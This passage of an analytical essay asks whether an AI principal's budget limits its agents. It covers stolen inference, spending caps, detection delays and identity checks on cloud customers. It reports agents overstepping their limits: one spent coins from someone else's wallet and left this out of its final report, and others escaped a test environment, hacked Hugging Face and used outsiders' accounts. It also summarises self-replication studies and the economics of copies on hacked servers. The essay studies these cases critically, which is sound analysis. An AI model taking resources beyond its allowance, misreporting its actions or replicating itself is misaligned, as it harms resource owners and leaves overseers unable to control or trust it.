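The team responded with tighter restrictions and changes to the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

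### The test coins

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. The job included installing the app's programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers pay a fee to install a program there, using test coins that have no monetary value. OpenAI had given the agent no coins and no permission to spend any.

The agent first tried to get free coins legitimately, from services for developers, but failed. It then searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public, and found one with enough coins to cover the fees. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that in its logs the agent considered whether it had permission and concluded that spending the coins was acceptable because the phrase was public and the coins had no cash value. It finished the job and left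 the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, three months later, when it audited earlier runs.

Grigera Naón describes the agent as an internal research model, but Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model.

The agent took the coins from someone else's wallet to finish an assigned task. Using a public recovery phrase is much like using an API key left in public code, so the coins count as stolen even though the owner had done little to protect them. The loss was trivial, but this is the clearest of the three cases of an agent exceeding its allowance, because the allowance was zero and the agent could not have paid the fees without exceeding it.

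Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI's main worry was that a model may decide for itself that taking something will do little harm, and then act as if the owner had agreed. The model was roughly right about the harm in this case, but an agent that reasons this way could do much more damage if it misjudged the value of what it took, or decided that a large company wouldn't miss a few thousand dollars' worth of inference. The omission from the final report is perhaps more troubling for an honest principal, who may have no other way to learn what an agent has spent.

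### The outside accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents left the test environment, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test.

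Along the way, the models used four accounts on four other services, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026). They passed traffic through one and stored data in another. They only read the contents of the other two, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its models had entered a few more accounts during other tests.

The agents also used computing from outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, had left its sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) open to anyone on the internet, and the agents ran code in them. *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, an Axios article, reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this and said Modal's own platform had not been compromised. The sandboxes are probably separate from the four accounts, because the agents used exposed credentials to get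 into the accounts, and the sandboxes required none. Neither OpenAI nor Modal has said how much the computing the agents used was worth.

The relay and storage that the agents used outside the test environment were probably cheap, and OpenAI could easily have bought both. The agents went outside because OpenAI had given them no resources there, so this case is more like being refused access than being unable to afford computing. OpenAI also paid for the inference, which was the expensive part. It says the models used a substantial amount of inference to get out of the test environment.

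Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thinks they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks they had, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Hobbhahn's point matters more for the budget claim. A principal who sets a goal hasn't agreed to every means of reaching it, and OpenAI had not decided to use other people's accounts. But Woodward is right that the agents didn't need an aim of their own to take these resources.

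### What the three cases have in common

None of these cases shows an agent sustaining itself on stolen AI access. In each one, the developer ran the model and paid for its inference throughout, so the agent would have stopped if the developer had switched the model off. The agents took some worthless coins, a relay, storage and a place to run code from outsiders, but they didn't need any of these to keep running.

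All three principals were also large organisations or had one behind them, so the agents never came close to spending more than their principals could afford. If a student gave an agent their last $20, an agent that behaved the same way could spend more than the student has. This is an inference from agents working for rich companies, but nothing in the coin case depended on OpenAI's wealth.

A likely reason for this behaviour is that developers train agents to finish difficult tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. It suggests that an agent might take extra computing power simply because training rewards it for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that it has solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

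This explanation fits both OpenAI cases well. It also fits a September report by the non-profit Transluce, which Grigera Naón summarises, about OpenAI agents that tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks. It fits ROME badly, because mining didn't help ROME finish its work.

It's hard to tell how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour had 19 incidents by mid-October, but these include unauthorised access to data and changes to business systems as well as taking resources. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents performed, and they perform a great many.

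### How an agent might support itself

To escape its principal's budget altogether, an agent would have to keep running after the principal stopped paying. METR described this possibility in 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. "Replication" here means an agent setting up working copies of itself on other machines.

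An agent could copy itself in two ways. It could copy the whole model, including its weights (parameters), onto a machine with suitable chips, and the copy would then need only that machine and electricity. Or it could copy just the program that runs the agent, along with its instructions, and use a stolen API key to send requests to a model on the provider's servers. This second kind of copy takes up very little space and can run on almost any computer, but it works only as long as the key does.

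The largest AI companies used to give self-replication more weight in their safety policies. Anthropic listed it as a reason to apply stronger safeguards to a model, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for Palisade Research that tested whether models can now self-replicate, describes both changes.

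### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made an early attempt to measure models' ability to replicate themselves, called *RepliBench*. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping access to that computing power. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

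The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. The scoring is fairly generous, because a model passes a task if it succeeds in any of ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%, chance of passing. This is a sensible way to score an agent that can try again without being caught, but it is less informative when failed attempts attract attention.

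The results for money and computing are the most relevant to the budget claim. Models could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple identity check that required a photograph of an invented identity document and a matching selfie. In 2025, an agent with money could therefore rent computing, but it would have had trouble opening an account with providers that verified customers' identities.

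AISI expected better image generators to change this result. It also noticed that some models reported finishing tasks they hadn't attempted, or stopped when they detected the setting was simulated, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

By December 2025, success rates on AISI's replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the gains came only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted.

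These results are now mostly of historical interest. RepliBench tested the parts of replication separately, on models that several newer generations have replaced.

### Copies on hacked servers

Air and colleagues tested the whole process in the spring of 2026. They told agents to break into a server, find login details, and install a working model on it, along with the program and instructions that make the model an agent. The agents had to find the server's security flaw and work out how to exploit it without human help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

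Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so Claude and GPT could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen, an openly published model. The Qwen agents installed copies of their own weights. The percentages that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the table also gives the results for all runs.

| Model | Working copies, without refusals | Working copies, all runs |
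|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

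The figures that exclude refusals are a better measure of ability, while the figures for all runs are closer to what would happen if someone simply asked the model. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, within nine months, is large on both measures.

A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, each of which had a different flaw. With one attempt at each, its chance of getting through all three would be about one in 1,000, though an agent that stays undetected can try more than once.

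The researchers made the break-ins easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences and suitable graphics chips, and its login details were stored where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack, so the study didn't test whether agents could find vulnerable servers with the right chips. The researchers think this would probably be the main obstacle in practice. The agents were also following orders, so the study doesn't show what they would do unprompted.

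The Hugging Face break-in two months later makes it somewhat less reassuring that the targets were easy. OpenAI's agents got into a real company's production systems, which nobody had prepared for them, without being told to. But they didn't install copies of themselves, and they used a far more capable model than any that runs on one graphics chip.

### What a copy would cost to run

Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, according to Air and colleagues. The larger Qwen model needs two of the faster H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. A copy of the smaller model would therefore have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover the rental of its chip.

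Mining on a machine that costs $2 an hour would bring in only about four cents an hour. Almost any useful work would pay better, but the agent would have to find customers and a way to get paid without proving its identity.

Fraud could support many more copies. At $2 an hour, the computing that Ho Jun Jia got from AWS would keep about 1,200 copies of the smaller model running for three months. But Ho was posing as a rich man, and the models that AISI tested in 2025 could not have passed even a simple identity check. Current models might.

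An agent on hacked servers would pay no rent, but it would lose each machine when the owner noticed. If each copy makes *r* new copies a day and lasts *T* days, it leaves behind *r* × *T* copies on average, and the population grows only if that number is greater than one. Air and colleagues cite Mandiant's finding that organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If *T* is ten, each copy has to make just over one new copy every ten days. At a success rate of 33%, it would have to find and attack about three suitable servers in that time.

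Both numbers are probably too favourable to the agent. The 33% comes from servers with no defences. An owner is also likely to notice a model running on an expensive graphics chip sooner than they would notice a spy copying a few files, especially if they need the chip. If copies lasted one day, each would have to find about three suitable servers a day. The best targets would also run out as the copies spread, since few servers on the internet have the necessary chips.

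An agent with a stolen API key wouldn't need to find scarce chips, and it could keep using a model such as Claude or GPT, whose weights it can't copy. The key stolen from METR supplied about $29,000 worth of inference a day, enough for about 580 of the 100-step tasks at the invented token price. But the agent would have to send every request through the model's provider, which can read the requests and revoke the key.

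## What limits stolen computing power

A thief who uses *u* dollars' worth of inference a minute for *t* minutes gets *u* × *t* dollars' worth in total. A quota limits *u* by restricting how fast an account can use a model, while quick detection shortens *t*. A spending cap is supposed to stop the total from passing a set amount.

### Quotas and spending caps

Google caps each account's monthly spending on Gemini, and Google's *Billing* lists the caps. The last column of the table shows how many of the 100-step tasks described earlier each cap would cover, at the invented price of $50 a task.

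| Tier | What the customer needs | Monthly cap | Tasks under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | 5 |
| 2 | $100 in payments, and 3 days since the first | $2,000 | 40 |
| 3 | $1,000 in payments, and 30 days since the first | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | 400 to 2,000 or more |

A $250 cap would be a serious obstacle for a reseller. To match the $600,000 worth of inference that the thief took from METR, a reseller would need keys to 2,400 accounts in the lowest tier and would need to use up the cap on each.

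Many small customers are above the lowest tier, though, because Google counts payments for all its cloud products when it decides whether to move an account up. A firm that has paid $50 a month for Maps for two years therefore qualifies for the top tier even if it has never used Gemini. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes a customer who believed their bills were capped at $250. After the article appeared, Google said it would keep raising the caps automatically.

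A thief's spending can push an account up a tier. Someone found an app that a customer named Davies had left open on Google's cloud and sent about 60,000 requests through it, running up a bill of about $18,000. Davies's account had a cap of $2,000, but Google upgraded the account without notifying him, according to Tom's Hardware. Tech & Business reports that the upgrade came during the attack, when the charges passed $1,000. In effect, the thief's use counted towards Davies's payment history.

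Google presumably raises caps automatically because it doesn't want to cut off a customer whose app suddenly becomes popular. OpenAI also moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more.

Customers can set lower limits themselves. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits, which stop use, and alerts, which, like Google's, only warn the customer. OpenAI had withdrawn its hard limits by October 2025. That month, ea016 wrote on a technology forum that a leaked key could now cost a customer in the top tier $200,000 a month (*OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*). OpenAI brought hard limits back on 22 July 2026, according to Baker (2026) in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*.

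Baker counts five spending controls that large AI and cloud companies introduced or restored between June and August 2026. He says the controls from Anthropic and AWS limit spending on a single agent run, while those from OpenAI and Google limit total monthly spending. A per-run limit helps an owner whose agent gets stuck in a loop, but it does less against a thief, who can start another run.

Even a hard cap takes effect after a delay. If a cap of *L* dollars takes *d* minutes to act, a thief using *u* dollars of computing per minute can get up to *L* + *u* × *d*. The caps that customers set on their own Gemini projects lag by about ten minutes. With a $2,000 cap, a thief using $100,000 a day (a pace that some thieves in Mandiant's cases exceeded) would get about $2,700 of computing, 97% less than a full day's use.

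A faster thief could take more before a delayed spending cap took effect. Johnson describes the case of Rod Danan, whose company helps people prepare for job interviews and had never paid Google more than $50 a month. In March 2026 Google emailed him about a $3,000 charge, then charged another $5,000 in the five minutes he spent looking for the cause. By the time he shut off the service, the total was $10,138. Some of those charges may have been for earlier use, but if the thief really used $1,000 worth a minute, a ten-minute delay would let them use $10,000 worth beyond any cap.

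Google offers no caps to customers who pay by invoice, and these are probably often large companies with high quotas. It also warns that agent sessions and other long tasks can run past a project's cap. An intruder with administrator access may be able to raise the cap.

Prepayment is stricter, because all of a prepaid account's Gemini keys stop working shortly after the balance reaches zero, and a customer can prepay at most $5,000. Google began to require prepayment from some new customers in March 2026 and is moving existing ones over. Owners who turn on automatic top-ups lose this protection unless they also limit the top-ups. AWS lets customers set a spend limit that their bill cannot exceed, and warns them at 50%, 75% and 90% of that limit.

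### How long stolen access lasts

Victims have taken from minutes to weeks to notice the theft. Danan was looking for the cause within minutes of Google's first email. The Brazilian tyre shop received an automatic warning two hours after the attack, according to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. Davies got his alert the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card, and another A$15,000 went through while he was talking to support. METR's thief had three weeks before METR found out. Mandiant's median time to detection for break-ins of all kinds is ten days. The cases of stolen AI use are too few for a meaningful average, and they leave out victims who never noticed.

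A business that normally pays $50 a month is likely to notice a $3,000 charge at once, but heavy users such as METR may be slower to notice unusual charges. METR's dashboard also didn't let all staff see when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. Large customers also tend to have higher quotas, so the most valuable stolen access may also last the longest.

Late billing data makes the problem worse. In August 2025 Google's billing pages took up to 48 hours to show accurate usage, according to PPC Land (2026). Google still warns that its graphs of total cost can take 24 hours to update.

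AWS explained in earlier documentation that its tool for spotting unusual spending did not cover other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude. Sysdig had based its 2024 estimates on stolen access to Claude through Bedrock, so this tool would not have warned victims of that kind of theft. AWS (2026) extended the tool to these models on 19 August.

Revoking a key is quick once the owner knows which one the thief has. METR traced the unauthorized use to its researcher's server, cut off the researcher's access and replaced the credentials stored there. It has since shortened the life of its credentials, which limits a theft even if nobody notices it. A key that expires after a day gives a thief at most a day's quota. Thieves replace revoked access with new access, so an operation lasts longer than any one key.

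### Keys found in public code

Providers can also act before the owner does. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a customer says Google sent notice that it had suspended a project because of activity consistent with hijacking. Google thought the customer might have accidentally published a key or other credential. The customer still faced $1,900 in charges, so the suspension apparently came after the abuse had begun. This case is weak evidence of how fast Google usually acts, because customers whose keys it blocks in time have no charges to dispute.

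A provider would have to act within minutes to prevent the abuse altogether. When Entro Labs posted keys, strangers began probing them in as little as nine minutes.

It is also unclear how many thefts this could prevent. Google told Johnson that the vast majority of incidents start with compromised credentials, such as keys that customers leak on GitHub. Mandiant most often found stolen cloud credentials, which thieves can get in several ways. The two accounts may describe different victims, since Johnson's cases involved small businesses and Mandiant's involved companies that called in investigators. Searching public code would not have helped METR, whose thief got the key from an agent on an exposed server. Google also could not block every key it found on a web page, because customers had to put their Maps keys there for the maps to work.

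Restricting what each key can do is more reliable. A key that works only for Maps is useless for running an agent, even if the key is public. In the report that Sugue covered, Google recommends limiting keys to particular models and uses. It also recommends stronger login checks, which help against stolen passwords but not stolen API keys, because a program sends the key without logging in.

### Scarce processors

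A shortage of advanced chips hardly affects a thief who uses a hosted model, because the provider supplies the chips. A thief who runs an open model on a hijacked account has to order the machines. InfoQ (2026) relays advice to block an organisation's accounts from ordering expensive types of machine. This would make it hard for a hijacker to run a large open model on those accounts, but would not protect access to hosted models on Bedrock.

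Scarcity matters much more for training models than for running agents. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost $50 million to train. Ho Jun Jia got about a tenth of that in computing power from AWS over three months, and only by posing as a rich man. Training a large model also takes many chips that work closely together. Small thefts from a hundred victims would therefore not be enough for a training run, though they could run a hundred agents, since each agent can work alone.

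### What the provider can still see

The company that runs a hosted model such as Claude or GPT can refuse a harmful request sent with a stolen key and look for signs of misuse. Anthropic described the hacktivist who used stolen API keys, though by then the person had sustained a campaign against several victims. Refusals can also fail. Microsoft alleged that Storm-2139 altered the company's services to make images they normally wouldn't.

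How much a provider refuses depends partly on whose key is being used. METR keeps ordinary keys to public models separate from keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. The thief in March got an ordinary key. A key to a model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous, even with the same quota. Some customers also have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their prompts, which would make the theft of their keys harder to investigate.

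Cloud companies that rent out machines see less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that they already collect a good deal of customer information for billing and maintenance, but typically can't inspect some kinds of data, by design. Egan and Heim note that some services make it technically impossible for the cloud company to look at a customer's data. A thief who runs an open model on hijacked machines, or someone who uses an unsecured Ollama server, therefore avoids a model provider's refusals but can't run Claude or GPT that way.

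Refusals make stolen access less useful for crimes such as hacking and fraud, but they do little to keep a principal within a budget. An agent that writes ordinary business software with a stolen key sends no requests that a provider would want to refuse.

### Arrest and prosecution

Police and courts have stopped some large operations, but slowly. A Singapore court sentenced Ho more than four years after AWS suspended his account. Parks went to prison four years after his scheme ended, and the Ukrainian police made their arrest a year after the cloud provider contacted Europol. By then, each man had used an amount of computing power that few people could afford.

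Parks forfeited less than he had mined, so the prison sentence was probably the greater deterrent, but it deters only people who expect to be caught. Ho and Parks both corresponded with their providers for months, but someone who buys resold access with cryptocurrency never deals with the provider or the victim. METR does not report that anyone has identified its thief.

### Who bears the loss

The contract makes the customer liable for a thief's use, but providers sometimes forgive the bill. Google at first told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund, but it reimbursed him and another customer after Johnson's article named them. Tech & Business reported that Davies took several days to reach a person at Google. Google later waived his charge too.

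Other customers had less success, at least at first. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the Mexican firm with the $82,314 bill had received no reduction by early March 2026, and that Google considered customers responsible for securing their credentials. The customer in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* had been waiting for over two months, while support staff kept asking for another five to seven business days. Nobody has published the share of disputed bills that Google forgives. The refunds that followed press coverage suggest that ordinary customers may have a worse chance than these cases imply.

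Customers can ask their bank to reverse a charge, as the Brazilian shop did, but this can backfire. In 2025 Google mistakenly charged some Gemini customers for images they had never made. PPC Land reports that when one of them disputed the charge with a bank, Google disabled the customer's payments across its services, including its app store and YouTube. A theft victim who disputes a charge might run the same risk.

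Refund policy affects who has a reason to prevent theft. Suppose a thief runs up a $10,000 bill for inference that cost the provider $4,000 to supply (an invented figure). The provider makes $6,000 if the customer pays, but loses $4,000 if it forgives the bill. A provider that always forgave such bills would have a strong financial reason to introduce better warnings and caps that take effect sooner. METR's developer was in roughly this position, because it had given away the credits the thief used.

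Charging customers something for stolen usage is defensible, because they decide where to keep their keys and might be less careful if theft cost them nothing. Some might also run up a large bill themselves and blame a thief. But this argument is weak for people who published a Maps key because Google told them to. Google was also better placed than its Mexican customer to notice that spending had risen to roughly 455 times the usual level, since the usage passed through Google's systems in real time.

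### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are before doing business with them, a practice known as "know your customer". Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing for advanced AI. Once a customer's use approached a set amount, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

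The proposal targets the training of the most powerful models. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, and they leave out inference. Parks's $3.5 million worth of computing was about 7% of GPT-4's estimated training cost, so he would have stayed far below the threshold, as would a thief who ran a few thousand agent tasks.

Cloud companies sell privacy and would resist inspecting their customers' work, so Egan and Heim's scheme relies on chip-hours and other information providers already have. The scheme could also be expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for computing because few customers would reach the threshold. They also expect evasion. An AI developer could split a project among several accounts, just as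 some bank customers split their money into smaller amounts when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The rule would also cover free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), so it could affect some of the freejackers who fall far below Egan and Heim's threshold. Another law firm's summary, Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, lists audits, government approval of each company's programme, and civil and criminal penalties. These would be a considerable burden, especially for small providers.

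The proposal implemented two executive orders, one on cyberattacks and one on AI, as Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The bureau appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the rule.

Checking customers' identities would not stop someone from hijacking an account, because the real owner has already passed the check. It also would not stop an employee from misusing an employer's account, or anyone from using an unsecured server, which has no customers to check. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI agent might try to acquire computing power for itself, and suggest verifying that whoever uses the computing power is a legitimate legal entity. An agent with a stolen key could get past such a check, because the account belongs to a real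 company.

The checks could block false accounts, but not reliably. Ho had forged driving licences for other people and held Merrill's personal details, so a request for identity documents might not have stopped him. Parks registered some of his accounts through his own companies. If the checks made false accounts much harder to open, verified accounts would become more valuable, and resellers would have more reason to buy stolen keys to them.

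Egan and Heim's proposal includes having providers keep watching for use that doesn't fit a customer's stated purpose, which could help victims of hijacking. Danan's company, for example, had used Google for maps before its account suddenly began generating thousands of dollars' worth of video. A bank that saw a similar change on a credit card might block the card and contact the owner. A cloud company could do much the same with the usage records it already keeps for billing, without asking customers for new documents.

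## Does stolen computing power defeat the budget claim?

The budget claim's second premise is that principals pay roughly the provider's price for their agents' computing. This is not true of every principal, since METR's thief used about $600,000 worth of inference and paid nothing. The claim is more useful as a rule of thumb that a principal with little money will have an agent with little computing. Whether that rule holds depends on how much computing a poor principal could get by other means and what an agent could do with it.

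### What $100 a month buys

Suppose a principal can spend $100 a month on an agent. The estimate below combines published prices and documented thefts with several assumptions, and doesn't measure anyone's actual use.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most of what an agent reads is repeated text, which is much cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the price of repeated text as $0.20 per million tokens, after an initial charge of $10 per million to store it.

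The bill therefore depends heavily on how much of the text is reread. In *Two Meters* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo priced ten days of coding-agent sessions and found that reread text made up 67% of the cost on Fable 5, an earlier model. If the remaining cost was split evenly between new text and output, about 97.5% of the tokens were reread, 2% were new and 0.5% were output. At Fable 5.2's prices, a million tokens in that mix cost about 60 cents, with each of the three types accounting for about 20 cents.

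The 100-step task, which costs $50 at the invented price of $10 per million tokens, would cost about $3 at this rate. That seems the right order of magnitude. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its High setting cost an average of $6.72 a task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an agent's changes are good enough to add to a real program.

Converting tokens into hours also requires assuming that the agent spends half its time writing and half waiting for programs to run. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the model's writing speed at 98 tokens a second. An hour of work then produces about 176,000 output tokens, uses 35 million tokens in all and costs about $21.

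For a hijacked account, the table uses the average rate of the METR theft, about $29,000 a day, and varies how long the access lasts. Ten days is Mandiant's median time to detect a break-in of any kind. The unlimited plan costs the same as Jet Night's. The table assumes the plan works for half of a 30-day month and the subscriber runs one agent whenever it is working.

| How the principal gets access | Worth at list price | Model tokens | Hours of agent work |
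|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 at list price | $100 | 167 million | 4.7 |
| Pays $100 to a reseller at 50% off | $200 | 333 million | 9.4 |
| Pays $100 to a seller of keys at 80% off | $500 | 833 million | 24 |
| Pays $60 for an unlimited plan | $7,600 | 12.7 billion | 360 |
| Hijacks an account for ten minutes | $200 | 336 million | 9.5 |
| Hijacks an account for an hour | $1,200 | 2 billion | 57 |
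| Hijacks an account for a day | $29,000 | 48 billion | 1,370 |
| Hijacks an account for ten days | $290,000 | 480 billion | 13,700 |
| Hijacks an account for three weeks | $600,000 | 1 trillion | 28,000 |

The number of hours is a rough estimate, since an agent that wrote without pausing would use up $100 in about two hours and 20 minutes, and one that spent most of its time waiting could make it last all day. These assumptions hardly affect the comparison between buying computing power and hijacking it. If a thief uses *u* dollars' worth a day for *t* days, the theft is worth *u* × *t*/*B* times the monthly budget *B*, whatever a token costs. At $29,000 a day, the thief uses more than $100 worth in five minutes, and one day's theft equals 290 months of a $100 budget.

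An owner would have to act very quickly to keep a thief's use below $100. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that in one case the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If each request had cost three cents, the average for a step of the 100-step task, the total would have been about $6,000. The requests may have been much shorter, but even at a twentieth of a cent each they would have cost about $100.

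Many stolen keys are worth far less than METR's. Google caps accounts in its lowest Gemini tier at $250 a month, so a key to one would give this principal at most two and a half months' budget, or about 12 hours of work at the prices in the table.

The table also makes the unlimited plan look better than it is, because it compares a flat fee with a price per token. Comparable official subscriptions start at about $100 a month and have usage limits instead of per-token billing. According to paddo, some of Claude's heaviest subscribers complained in September 2026 that they had used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. A subscriber who did this around the clock for 30 days would get 36 to 48 hours of work, if the five-hour limit were the only one. On these figures, the stolen plan gives about eight to ten times as much as an official one, while the table suggests about 76 times as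 much.

The principal also needs enough work for the agents to do. Using 1,370 hours of work in a day means running about 57 agents at once. Someone with a single program to fix would probably run out of tasks long before the key stopped working.

### An AI company's daily spending

Ho Jun Jia stole $5.2 million of computing from AWS over three months, the largest documented theft backed by actual bills. Suppose a leading AI company spends $10 billion a year on computing, an invented figure that is probably too low. That is about $27 million a day, so the company would need less than five hours to spend what Ho stole. The bill of almost $1 million that Mandiant investigated would cover less than an hour of the company's computing.

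Resellers do somewhat better because they pool many thefts. Palo Alto Networks writes that resellers can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. If those fees also accrue in a single day, they come to around 1% of the imaginary company's spending, and the reseller's customers have to share the computing power they pay for.

Even the $106 million that Sysdig's ratio implies for the Ukrainian mining case, which the man allegedly took two years to use, would last the company only about four days. Ranking principals by budget could therefore be badly wrong about a student and a small start-up, but it would still correctly put a leading AI company far above both.

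### What extra computing adds

Theft doesn't affect the first premise, that an agent can do more with more computing power, but test results that Franzen reports give a reason to doubt it. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at its highest setting on FrontierCode 2.0, the average cost rose to $44.70 a task, but the score was lower than at the next setting down.

The premise still holds despite this result, because a principal with computing to spare can choose the cheaper setting and use the rest on other tasks. A budget of $100 pays for about 15 tasks at $6.72 each and two at $44.70. However, the result is a reason not to read the table as a measure of ability, because a thief with 290 times the budget can attempt 290 times as many tasks but may be no better at the hardest one.

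Price per token is also an unreliable guide to what a budget can achieve. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for new text and output, but at its highest setting it averaged $12.82 a task for nearly the same score that Fable reached at $6.72. A poor principal who can't get stolen access may therefore gain more from choosing the right model and setting than from a reseller's 40% discount.

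### Skill, time and honesty

Breaking into a cloud account takes skill, but buying stolen computing power doesn't, so theft does more than replace a limit on budget with a limit on skill. Palo Alto Networks found many advertisements on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao, where customers can buy a reseller's credits anonymously, with about as much skill as any other online purchase takes.

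A buyer with $1,000 still gets ten times as much computing power as one with $100, unless the plan is unlimited. Poor principals can do more than the budget claim predicts, but still less than rich ones who use the same reseller.

Stolen access may also fail at any time, so an agent that must run a business for a year can't rely on it. A mixer is more reliable than a single key, and Palo Alto Networks has seen attackers add exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. But the whole service can still disappear.

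An attacker can do serious damage within the life of an ordinary stolen key. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into a company's cloud environment and set up agents that planned, built and ran a campaign to collect credentials. The agents fixed their own programming errors and harvested thousands of credentials in less than six hours. At $21 an hour each, ten agents working for six hours would cost about $1,300. The attacker was after money and could probably have afforded that, so the case isn't evidence that the campaign depended on stolen inference.

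Some developers who buy from resellers don't suspect anything, so the exceptions to the budget claim aren't all criminals. An employer or regulator who worries about careless people rather than thieves may therefore be misled if they use budgets as a guide to what those people's agents can do. The developers may also become victims themselves. Palo Alto Networks warns that a reseller can search their sessions for sensitive data to use against them later.

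An agent working for an honest principal may also take resources on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did with the test coins. So far, this exception is small in money terms.

### Capability and power

Even if a poor principal gets as much computing as a rich one, their agent may still accomplish much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable AI system can have little power if people don't give it the means to act.

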